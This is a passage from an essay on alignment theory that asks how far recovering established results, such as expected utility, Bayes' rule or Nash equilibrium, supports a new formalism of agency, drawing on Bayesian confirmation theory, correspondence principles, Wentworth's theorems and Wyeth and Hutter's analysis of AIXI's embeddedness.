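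The same paper lists automated safety verification as impossible. Classical theorems show that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever do something harmful. But people can prove that particular programs are safe, especially programs they wrote with a proof in mind. Restricting verification to such programs removes the theorems' premise that the verifier must handle every case, much as practical compression drops the requirement to shorten every file.

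*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which cites several recent impossibility papers, calls for scrutiny of the assumptions behind alignment research. The assumptions behind impossibility results need the same scrutiny, because stronger premises make a theorem easier to prove but limit it to fewer real systems.

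## How much should recovery raise confidence in a formalism?

Recovering an established result can be evidence that a formalism is right, but it isn't proof, whereas an impossibility theorem can refute a claim about a formalism outright. We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how strong the evidence from a recovery is.

A formalism is sound, as the term is used here, if it gives the right answers to new problems as well as old ones. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has counted how many formalisms turn out to be sound. Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 proposed formalisms are sound, so we start with 10 percent confidence in a new one. Suppose also that 95 of those 100 are shown to recover the old result. The other five might depart from it for a good reason, or the proof might be too hard to find.

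We learn more from a recovery when fewer of the 900 unsound formalisms also recover the result. If their authors built them to match it, perhaps 80 percent, or 720, recover it. Then 815 formalisms recover the result in total, and 95 of those, or about 12 percent, are sound. If only 10 percent of the unsound ones recover it, the total is 185, and the same 95 sound formalisms make up about 51 percent.

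| Unsound formalisms that recover the result | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 12 percent | 3 percent |
| 10 percent | 51 percent | 0.6 percent |

In both rows, failure is stronger evidence than success. In the first row, success multiplies the odds that the formalism is sound by about 1.2, while failure divides them by 4. In the second, success multiplies the odds by 9.5 and failure divides them by 18. If sound formalisms recover the result 95 percent of the time, failure is the stronger evidence whenever unsound ones recover it between 5 and 95 percent of the time. But failure is uncommon when matching is easy. In the first row, more than four fifths of formalisms pass, so the test usually provides little evidence.

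Recovering a second result can help a lot. Two recoveries of the harder kind would raise our confidence from 10 percent to about 91 percent, while two of the easier kind would raise it only to about 14 percent. This assumes that recovering one result doesn't make an unsound formalism more likely to recover the other. Infra-Bayesianism recovers expected utility and Bayes' rule, but both proofs rely on its values being linear when there is only one distribution, so the second recovery adds less than the first.

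Theorists can also keep revising their definitions until the proof works. If unsound formalisms revised this way recover the result as often as sound ones do, recovery shouldn't change our confidence. Readers rarely see the discarded drafts, but they can try to estimate how easy the result was to recover by looking for bad formalisms that also recover it, as we did with the bad rule for credal sets.

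### Evidence that everyone already had

The old result in a recovery is usually well known. Nash published his theorem 65 years before anyone connected it to reflective oracles. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, argues that Bayes' rule gives such evidence no weight. Let T be a new theory and e a fact that it implies. If everyone already knows e, then P(e) is 1, and P(e | T) is 1 as well, so

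P(T | e) = P(e | T) P(T) / P(e) = P(T).

Yet scientists often argue from old evidence. Copernicus relied on observations made over thousands of years, and Newton used Kepler's laws to argue for universal gravitation. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravity by explaining an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century.

One reply is to use the probability that e would have had if nobody had known it. This is easy for coin tosses. If a coin lands heads twice and tails once, we use the probability of that result before the tosses. Glymour doubts that it works for Mercury, because no single event made astronomers certain of the anomaly. Urbain Le Verrier calculated it in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb found a substantially higher value around 1890. The same difficulty arises with Nash's theorem. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted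 agents that play as game theory prescribes, so if nobody had known any game theory, they probably wouldn't have defined reflective oracles.

Jefferys argues in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error. Statisticians do learn from data they collected years ago. They calculate how probable each hypothesis makes the data, and this probability doesn't rise to 1 when the data come in. But they also need to know how probable the data are if the hypothesis is false, which is hard to say without a specific rival. For example, "Einstein's theory is false" doesn't give the anomaly in Mercury's orbit a definite probability.

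Daniel Garber proposed a solution that suits recoveries better. In 1915, physicists learned that Einstein's theory implies the anomaly, so they should update on that. Similarly, the new information in 2015 was the proof that connects Nash's theorem, which was already known, to reflective oracles. The calculation above takes this approach, because it updates on the discovery that a formalism recovers the old result.

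Garber's solution requires a reasoner who can be uncertain about logical facts, which classical probability theory doesn't allow. Logical inductors can be uncertain in this way, but they become coherent only in the limit. So we still have no complete theory of what the 95 and 80 percent in the calculation mean, although we can use them as rough estimates.

### Does it matter that the authors aimed for the match?

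Many researchers who propose a new formalism know from the start which results they want to recover. Philosophers of science have long debated whether knowing a result in advance weakens the support it gives a theory. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) reports that early writings defined a prediction as a consequence of a theory that nobody had verified when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation as one that somebody had. Predictivists hold that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it. At one extreme, Ronald Giere argued in the 1980s that only predictions provide support. At the other, John Maynard Keynes thought the difference didn't matter.

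By the early definition, every recovery is an accommodation. But Deborah Mayo, on the blog Error Statistics, points out that a known fact can be new to a theory if nobody used it to construct the theory. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit was new to general relativity in this sense, because it followed from Einstein's equations and he hadn't used it to construct them.

Mayo credits John Worrall with the best account of this kind of novelty. On his account, novelty depends on whether scientists used the data to set a theory's free parameters. The general form of the bad rule values an act at L + k(H − L), where L and H are the act's lowest and highest expected utilities. A bet on urn B has an L of 40 and an H of 60, and a bet on urn A is worth 50, so the rule fits the choices of Ellsberg's subjects if k is below one half. A theorist who sets k to 0 to fit those choices can't then cite them as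 support for the general form, because a k above one half would have fitted the opposite choices.

But the rule agrees with expected utility on single distributions for every value of k, so nobody needs that agreement to set k. If we considered only free parameters, this easy recovery would count as a real success. So we also have to treat the choice of formula as a free choice, which makes the account harder to apply.

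Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a bad method only when scientists don't guard against overfitting. A theory overfits when it matches its data so closely that it predicts new data badly. For example, the line y = 1 + 2x and the curve y = (7 + 2x²)/3 both pass through the points (1, 3) and (2, 5), but at x = 10 the line gives 21 and the curve gives 69. Glymour uses a similar pair of curves to show that we can't choose between two such curves just by expecting the pattern to continue, because the data fit both.

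A formalism can have enough adjustable parts to match every established result its author had in mind and still give bad answers elsewhere. This resembles overfitting, although overfitting usually means fitting random errors in the data, which established theorems don't contain. One safeguard is to fix the definitions and then test them on an established result that played no part in choosing them. Appel and Kosoy's work on regret bounds is a partial example. It came five years after the basic definitions of infra-Bayesianism, and some classical results carried over while others didn't.

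An author's intentions therefore matter mainly as evidence of how likely an unsound formalism was to match the old result. They are a reason to put that probability at 80 percent instead of 10. A reader who can see from the definitions how easy the match was learns little more from the author's intentions. The bad rule would be no better if its author had noticed by accident that it agreed with expected utility.

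We also have to avoid counting a recovery twice. Suppose we start with 10 percent confidence in a formalism because it comes from a research group that publishes only formalisms that recover old results. That figure already accounts for the recovery, so we shouldn't raise it when we read the proof.

### Judging axioms by their consequences

Mathematicians face a similar problem with new axioms, which they can't test by experiment either. The standard axioms of set theory leave some questions open, such as whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel thought a new axiom could earn support through its "success" even if it isn't compelling in itself. A successful axiom has many consequences that mathematicians can also prove without it, but it makes the proofs much simpler and easier to find, and may let one proof replace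 many.

Gödel mentions the axioms for the real numbers, which intuitionist mathematicians rejected. The prime number theorem, which describes roughly how many primes there are up to n, is an example of the kind of support he had in mind. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin each proved it using complex analysis. About half a century later, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found proofs that don't use complex analysis, which confirmed that the more powerful methods had given the right answer.

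Gödel's standard is more demanding than recovery. Adding an axiom never removes a theorem, so even a false axiom lets us prove every old result. By his standard, an axiom gains support only if it makes old results easier to prove or leads to new ones that mathematicians can check in other ways. We can apply the same standard to formalisms for agents. Reflective oracles meet it fairly well, because they helped solve the grain of truth problem, which arose from Kalai and Lehrer's work more than twenty years before anyone defined such an oracle. The bad rule for credal sets doesn't make anything about expected utility easier to prove.

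Philosophers call support for an axiom extrinsic if it comes from the axiom's consequences and intrinsic if it comes from the axiom's intuitive plausibility. In *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, Barton, Ternullo and Venturi argue that this distinction is neither clear nor precise. It can blur for theories of agents too. Someone may find an axiom about preferences plausible partly because they already accept the choices it recommends. Its plausibility and its agreement with those choices are then not two separate reasons to accept it. In *Logical Predictivism*, Martin and Hjortland (2020) go further than Gödel and argue that theories of logic make predictions and offer explanations, as scientific theories do.

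The comparison with mathematics fails because checking a consequence means something different in alignment theory. The proofs of 1896 established the prime number theorem, and Selberg and Erdős's proofs confirmed it by other means. Nash's theorem is also true, but it establishes only that every finite game has an equilibrium, and no proof of it can show that agents will or should play one.

### How good is the old theory?

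In physics, a recovery lets evidence for the old theory support the new one. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Confirmation and Reduction*, use Bayesian methods to argue that once scientists have derived one theory from another, the two confirm each other. Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, corrects several problems in their analysis. His main example is the derivation of the gas law pV = nkT from the theory that a gas consists of moving particles. The derivation needs a bridge law, in this case that temperature is proportional to the particles' average kinetic energy.

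Tešić proves that evidence for the old theory supports the new one if three conditions hold: the evidence is more probable if the old theory is true, the old theory is more probable if the derived version of it is true, and the assumptions used to derive that version are more probable if the new theory is true. The amount of support grows with our confidence in the bridge law. For reflective oracles, the bridge law is the claim that an oracle's random answers represent a player's decision to randomise. If we doubt that claim, evidence for Nash equilibrium should raise our confidence in the formalism less.

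Tešić also reports two conditions that Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues use to rule out trivial derivations. The old theory must not follow from the additional assumptions alone, and those assumptions must fit the concepts of the new theory. An arbitrary decision theory with the added clause "in ordinary problems, do what CDT recommends" agrees with CDT on ordinary problems, but it fails the first condition because the agreement follows from the clause alone.

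A simpler calculation shows how much evidence for an old theory can raise confidence in a new formalism. Suppose that the formalism implies the old theory in the old theory's own domain, that we start with 10 percent confidence in the formalism and 50 percent in the old theory, and that new evidence bears on the formalism only through the old theory. Evidence with probability 0.9 if the old theory is true and 0.1 if it is false raises our confidence to 90 percent in the old theory and 18 percent in the formalism. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, our confidence rises only to about 56 percent in the old theory and about 11 percent in the formalism. Even certainty about the old theory would raise our confidence in the formalism only to 20 percent. As Glymour notes about theories in general, a theory can never be more probable than its consequences.

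Expected utility has never had the kind of evidence that Newtonian mechanics had when relativity recovered it. The theory fails to describe how many people choose in a problem that Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

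No utility function fits both choices. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from each, so the independence axiom requires people to choose the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, initially chose as most people do and then decided he had made a mistake. Others think the axiom is wrong, so the theory is also disputed as advice about how to choose.

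Nash equilibrium has a mixed record of predicting how people play. Mark Walker and John Wooders found that tennis players at Wimbledon and other tournaments won about equally often when serving left and right, as equilibrium requires, but switched sides too often for their serves to be random. In an experiment that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, but the average was about 37 when people first played, so the best choice was about 25 and a player who chose 0 would have lost.

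Alignment theorists could reply that they study idealised agents, so experiments on people don't count against their theories. This is reasonable, but then successful predictions about people, such as the ones about tennis players, provide little support either. Support for the old theory has to come from arguments about what ideal agents would do, and a new formalism that recovers the theory gains only as much support as those arguments provide.

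The new theory can also support the old one. Fallenstein and colleagues derive Nash equilibrium from agents that follow CDT and share an oracle. Someone who found those assumptions compelling but doubted Nash equilibrium could treat the recovery as a reason to take it more seriously.

### Catching mistakes

A recovery can show that a formalism's definitions mean what their author intended, even when it does little to show that the formalism is sound. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 30 percent of draft formalisms contain a slip in a definition, that a slip prevents the recovery 90 percent of the time, and that drafts without a slip always recover the result. If a draft recovers the result, the probability that it contains a slip falls from 30 percent to about 4 percent, though most drafts without slips may still be unsound.

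The infra-Bayesian update shows how the check works. Suppose Kosoy and Appel had forgotten to subtract h(0 ⋆ g), the value of the branches the agent didn't observe, and defined the updated value as h(f ⋆ g)/h(1 ⋆ g). In the earlier example with the fair or double-headed coin, this would give 0.65/0.9, or about 0.72, while Bayes' rule gives 2/3, so the error would be obvious. But they would have missed it if they had tested the formula only on cases where the agent gets nothing in the unobserved branches, because the wrong formula then gives 0.5/0.75, which is also 2/3.

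## Is recovery necessary for trusting a formalism, and is it sufficient?

In 1971 the philosopher of science Heinz Post argued that a new theory is acceptable only if it recovers its predecessor. Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, writes Post's general correspondence principle as

S* = T(L | Q).

Here S* is the well-confirmed part of the old theory, L | Q is the new theory restricted to a condition Q, and T translates the new theory's terms into the old one's. For relativity and Newtonian mechanics, Q is the condition that bodies move much slower than light. Post wanted scientists to throw theories that fail this test in the "wastepaper basket".

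Post found quantum mechanics to be the one obvious exception in three centuries of physics and chemistry. He thought it doesn't strictly reduce to classical mechanics because it is incomplete. But Hartmann calls quantum mechanics the best theory we have today, so if it fails the test, that is a reason to doubt the test.

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, collected many more exceptions. He was arguing against the view that successful theories are approximately true and that later theories therefore keep them as limiting cases. On his definition, an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if the new theory gives a value to every variable in the old one, and the values match, at least closely, under suitable conditions. Nineteenth-century physicists had theories about the density and compressibility of the aether, the medium they believed light travels through.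 Relativity has no aether, so no limit of it can give the aether a density. Laudan also knew of nobody who had criticised the wave theory of light for dropping the mechanisms of the earlier particle theory.

Saunders's *To What Physics Corresponds* (1993) concedes that one can always find some theorem or explanation that a successor theory lost. He asks which losses matter, and argues that in the theories of motion and fields the mathematical structure usually survives. Ancient astronomers described the planets' paths by adding circular motions. Copernicus kept this method, and it survives as Fourier analysis, which writes a periodic motion as a sum of simple rotations. As for the aether, Saunders points out that nobody ever had a satisfactory mechanical model of light in empty space, so physicists lost no successful explanation when they gave up looking for one.

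Saunders limits his claim to highly mathematical theories with many confirmed quantitative applications and doubts that it extends to any other empirical science. Theories of agency are highly mathematical but have few confirmed applications.

Even in physics, the principle may lack a good justification. Shaffer (2008), in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle*, argues that it is really a guideline for building theories by keeping as much of a refuted theory as possible while removing its conflicts with the data. He finds no compelling reason for scientists to follow this guideline. The guideline is also hard to apply to theories of rational choice, because they have no agreed body of data to fit.

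It isn't always clear which theories the principle covers, either. Hartmann describes physicists trying to explain why some materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Some extended the established theory of ordinary superconductors, while others proposed models that don't reduce to it in any limit. Whether the second group made a mistake depends on whether both kinds of material show the same phenomenon. Theorists of agency face the same question when they study programs that read each other's code. If this is a new subject, a theory of it doesn't have to cover ordinary decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella.

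### What every good predictive model must contain

Wentworth's 2020 correspondence theorem identifies something that every adequate predictive model must retain. It concerns two observed variables whose joint distribution is known exactly. If the two are correlated, any model of how they arise must contain a hidden variable that accounts for the correlation, so that the two are independent given its value.

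Suppose two thermometers hang in a room that is cold half of the time and hot the other half. When the room is cold, each thermometer independently shows 4 or 5 degrees with equal probability. When it is hot, each independently shows 30 or 31. The joint probabilities are:

| | B shows 4 | B shows 5 | B shows 30 | B shows 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shows 4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| A shows 5 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
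| A shows 30 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| A shows 31 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Someone who has never heard of temperature could explain these readings with a different hidden variable, such as the speeds of all the air molecules. Suppose one value of this variable did not determine whether the room was cold or hot, so that A had a 0.9 probability of a low reading and B had a 0.1 probability of a high one. The readings are independent given the hidden variable, so A would be low and B high with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. But this never happens in the table, so every value of the hidden variable must determine whether the room is cold or hot. The model can contain much more than that, but anyone who knows the value of its hidden variable can work out the temperature class.

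Wentworth proves that such a shared quantity exists exactly when the two observations are linked only by a deterministic constraint. In the example, both readings must fall in the same class, and within that class they vary independently.

The theorem no longer applies if the thermometers sometimes disagree about the class. One model could then treat A's reading as the source of the correlation, while another treats B's as the source. Anything both models contain must have the same distribution given a low reading on A as given a high reading on B, because the two readings sometimes occur together. The same holds for every other pair of readings, so this common content would carry no information about either thermometer's reading and couldn't explain why the two usually agree.

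Most correlations in the world are of this noisier kind, but combining many measurements reduces the error. If each reading gives the wrong class 10 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of eleven readings is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. The majorities of two separate groups of eleven readings will therefore almost always agree. Wentworth assumes, without proving it, that an approximate constraint still gives an approximate correspondence. If so, any future theory of gravity should contain something that corresponds to the gravitational constant, because different sets of measurements give the same value for it.

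This helps answer Saunders's question about which losses matter. Relativity had to include the speed of light, since different experiments had given the same value for it, but could do without the aether, whose density no two experiments had ever agreed on.

Wentworth's second theorem concerns maximum-entropy models, which use the least committal distribution that fits certain known averages. Suppose a factory's old model fits average daily orders of 40 green, 20 red and 10 blue widgets, and a new model based on other averages predicts orders better overall. The theorem implies that either the new model already gives the right averages for each colour, or a third model that fits both sets of averages predicts better still. Adding the old averages gives the model more parameters, which can be set to zero, so the combined model can't do worse than the new one.

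Wentworth calls the idea behind this theorem nearly trivial, but it suggests a more sensible attitude than Post's. A new model that gets the colours wrong may still be the best one available, and its failure shows how to improve it.

Both theorems assume enough data to reveal the true distribution or the true averages. They also concern predictive models, so they don't show that a new theory of rational choice must keep anything from the old one.

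### Verdicts, theorems and concepts

In a discussion of Wentworth's second theorem, one reader asked whether a new theory must also imply the same policy recommendations as the old one. Wentworth replied that if people have tried two policies and one did better by some measure, the new theory must reproduce that result. If the old theory only predicted that one would do better, the new theory may predict otherwise, but the difference should be tied to something the old theory predicted badly.

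This reply works when everyone accepts the measure. In Newcomb's problem, supporters of CDT and FDT agree about which agents end up richer but disagree about whether that makes those agents' choice rational, and no further predictions can settle that disagreement. The reader suggested using Egan's law more modestly, to reject theories that lead to paralysis or fanaticism while accepting smaller departures from normality. The maxmin rule would fail even this test if an agent applied it to every conceivable distribution at once.

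The demands one can make of a new formalism also depend on whether it is supposed to recover the old theory's verdicts, theorems or concepts. In physics, a theory can recover one of these without another. Hartmann notes that Niels Bohr's early model of the atom and quantum mechanics give the same values for the spectrum of hydrogen, although they start from very different assumptions. Relativity kept the word "mass" from Newtonian mechanics but arguably changed its meaning.

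A theory's verdicts are the choices it recommends in particular problems. It is reasonable to require a new theory to reproduce an old theory's verdict when the old theory's assumptions hold and something besides the old theory supports the verdict. Suppose an agent can bet $1 at even odds, 10,000 times, on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Expected utility theory, with utility equal to money, recommends betting on heads every time. The agent's expected gain is $2,000, and it is almost certain to gain between $1,700 and $2,300. Anyone who wants money can see that this is good advice without accepting any axioms. We would need a very good reason to accept a new theory that turned down these bets for such an agent. One-off gambles like Allais's have no long run of bets to check the advice against, so disagreeing with expected utility theory about them counts less against a new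 theory.

If the recovery is inexact, theorems about the old formalism's verdicts don't automatically carry over, and the failures are easy to overlook. Laudan complains that physicists and philosophers often call one theory a limiting case of another after deriving only some of the first theory's laws. The most important theorems to recover are those that users of the new formalism will rely on. For example, an agent that will spend most of its time predicting sequences should have an error bound like the one for Solomonoff's predictor, but the bound matters less for an agent that will rarely predict them.

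The hardest requirement to justify is that a new formalism keep the old one's concepts. A UDT agent never forms a posterior probability, yet in ordinary problems it acts as if it had one. If theorists had insisted that every new decision theory include updating, they would have rejected UDT before comparing any of its verdicts with CDT's. Laudan similarly argues that requiring new scientific theories to keep the entities of the old ones would freeze science in its present state. A quantity like the temperature class is an exception, because an agent that predicts both thermometers correctly must represent the class somehow, whatever decision theory it uses.

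Post's principle is therefore too strong for theories of agency. A formalism has a serious fault if it fails to recover a well-supported verdict on an ordinary problem, but many formalisms can drop old concepts and some old theorems without harm.

### An agent that stands outside its world

AIXI shows that recovering several established results is not sufficient either. Under suitable restrictions on its hypotheses, it reduces exactly to an ordinary expected-utility maximiser or to Solomonoff's predictor.

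Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" because it treats itself as separate from its environment. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. If a robot running an approximation of AIXI considers removing its own processor, it still assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. Any real AI runs on hardware inside the world it acts on, so AIXI leaves out an important part of what it was meant to describe.

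The most obvious remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions as well. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's distribution to predict the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards. Its hypotheses can then explain the agent's actions by the same laws as everything else.

This makes the agent treat its actions as evidence. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In the first, it presses the left button with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 whichever button it presses. In the second, it presses the left button with probability 0.1 and always gets 0. If it considers pressing left, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, so pressing left seems to be worth 0.9 and pressing right only 0.1. But the choice of button doesn't affect the reward in either hypothesis, and ordinary AIXI would value both buttons at 0.5.

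Theorists had usually assumed that joint AIXI fails, but hardly anyone had tried to prove it. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to what may be the simplest environment with rewards. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the number it chose. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI's distribution gives to the whole record of rewards goes to zero. On that sequence, joint AIXI never settles on the rule that the reward equals the action, which a person would notice within a few rounds.

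AIXI's own distribution can't fail this way. If the copying environment has a weight of 1/8, the probability of the whole record never falls below 1/8, because this environment predicts every reward with certainty. A thousand predictions with a probability of 0.99 each would give the record a probability of only about 0.00004, so AIXI's predictions must eventually become almost perfect. Joint AIXI stays closer to the old theory than AIXI does, because it uses Solomonoff's distribution unchanged, but it loses this guarantee.

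The result is limited because it requires an uncomputable sequence of actions, which Wyeth and Hutter choose adversarially. In practice, joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. They proved that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee, which is weaker than proving that it would behave badly.

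A small change to the distribution restores part of the guarantee. Some of Solomonoff's programs stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. Dividing each probability by their sum corrects this. For example, if the probabilities are 0.72 for a 1 and 0.01 for a 0, the first rises to about 0.99. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this correction, the predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the agent takes. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but that question is open.

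They also mention another way to combine the hypotheses, in which the agent first turns each hypothesis about whole histories into an environment, then weights these environments only by how well they predict observations and rewards. In the example with the buttons, the agent's choice would no longer shift the weights, and both buttons would be worth 0.5. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every record at least as much probability as AIXI's distribution does, so it keeps AIXI's guarantee in the copying environment. Two ways of applying Solomonoff's idea to an agent's own actions can thus differ in whether they keep an old guarantee, and Solomonoff's theory of prediction gives no basis for choosing between them.

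Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, the version that uses a reflective oracle. Unlike the original, it is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its own actions are no longer a special case. They say this neatly resolves the problems they study. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and they find it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

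A more general formalism isn't necessarily a better theory. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. The model seems to cover every problem an agent faces from being part of its world, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

Reflective oracles also leave other gaps in AIXI. Kosoy, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, points out that AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by how briefly it describes the agent's own observations. Scientists instead look for simple descriptions of the world. The equations of physics are short, but equations for the colour at every point on someone's retina would be extremely complicated. So AIXI keeps the mathematical form of Occam's razor but applies it to the wrong descriptions.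 AIXI's utility also depends only on what it observes. A person may want fewer people to suffer from malaria, including people she will never hear about, but AIXI has no direct way to represent this goal.

### What theorists ask for besides recovery

Kosoy wants a theory of agents to come with guarantees. AIXI is optimal under its own prior, but that doesn't ensure that it does well in any particular environment. Learning theorists usually want a proof that an algorithm approaches the best possible performance for every source of data that meets certain assumptions. Kosoy wants similar results for groups of agents, such as a proof that they converge to a particular kind of equilibrium. In her funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she describes the eventual aim as formally proving, under clear and well-defined assumptions, that methods for aligning AI work.

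A guarantee is harder to achieve trivially than a recovery, because it concerns the new problems the formalism is meant to solve. The bad rule for credal sets recovers expected utility, but it can't guarantee an agent anything near the value the rule assigns to a bet. A guarantee can still be too weak, like the Pareto optimality Hutter proved for AIXI, or rest on assumptions that no real environment meets. A reader should therefore ask which bad agents a guarantee rules out and whether anyone can check its assumptions.

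Besides relying on guarantees, Kosoy recommends building a theory from plausible assumptions and counting it as evidence for the theory if it is rich, explains things, is useful in practice or has "synergy with other bodies of knowledge". By this standard, the axioms behind expected utility are one piece of evidence for it, but she gives more weight to the work it supports in control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. Recovery helps by connecting a new formalism to that work, but only if the connection lets someone prove or build something.

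She also asks critics of expected utility to offer a demonstrably better alternative, or to name a concrete problem that nobody can solve without one. The alternatives she finds useful arose from concrete problems, and she notes that one can still rewrite them in terms of expected utility. For example, an infra-Bayesian agent is equivalent to an expected-utility maximiser playing against an imaginary opponent, Murphy, whose goals are the opposite of the agent's. This reverses the usual recovery, because the new theory becomes a special case of the old one once someone adds a player to the problem. Infra-Bayesians can then use old theorems about two-player games, but the equivalence doesn't show that an agent should act as if Murphy existed.

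Wentworth looks for structure that every good model of the same data must share. Much of his recent work is on natural latents, hidden variables that, like the temperature class, make several observations independent and can be worked out from different parts of the data. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he argues that if such structure is natural, theorists can learn about it by checking how well their mathematics applies to many ordinary physical systems. He doubts that trial and error will work without a theory to narrow the search. He also expects human understanding to remain a bottleneck even if AI systems do part of the research, since people will have to tell real progress from slop. A proof that a new formalism recovers an old theorem won't help them much in judging this if an AI can also produce such proofs for bad formalisms.

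This criterion exposes a theory to failure in a way that recovery doesn't, because a gas or a crystal may lack the structure that the mathematics predicts. But a theorist can still choose examples that suit the theory. One reader of Wentworth's plans compared his approach to the mistake of jumping from a few observations to very general principles, which Francis Bacon attributed to Aristotle's followers.

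Other critics have doubted that a general theory of rationality exists. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against the view that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory, which he called "realism about rationality". If he was right, a formalism could recover all of classical decision theory and still be of little use for understanding the AI systems that companies build, because the classical theory would describe them poorly too. Ngo has since changed his position "dramatically" and now endorses something very close to the view he criticised. But the objection doesn't depend on whether he still believes it, and recoveries can't answer it because they only compare one idealised theory with another.

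Kosoy has a partial reply. She compares intelligence to the human body, whose basic plan of a spine, jointed limbs and fingers is probably enough to solve most of the physical problems that people can. The details of muscles and tissues make it more efficient. Similarly, she thinks a small number of ideas may explain what intelligent agents can do, if we ignore all but the largest differences in speed and data. This is a conjecture, but one of her group's projects could help test it. The project is a theory of how algorithms learn by exploiting the way the world is built from reusable parts, and she says it may explain why deep learning generalises to new data. If the theory makes definite predictions about this, researchers can compare them with trained networks.
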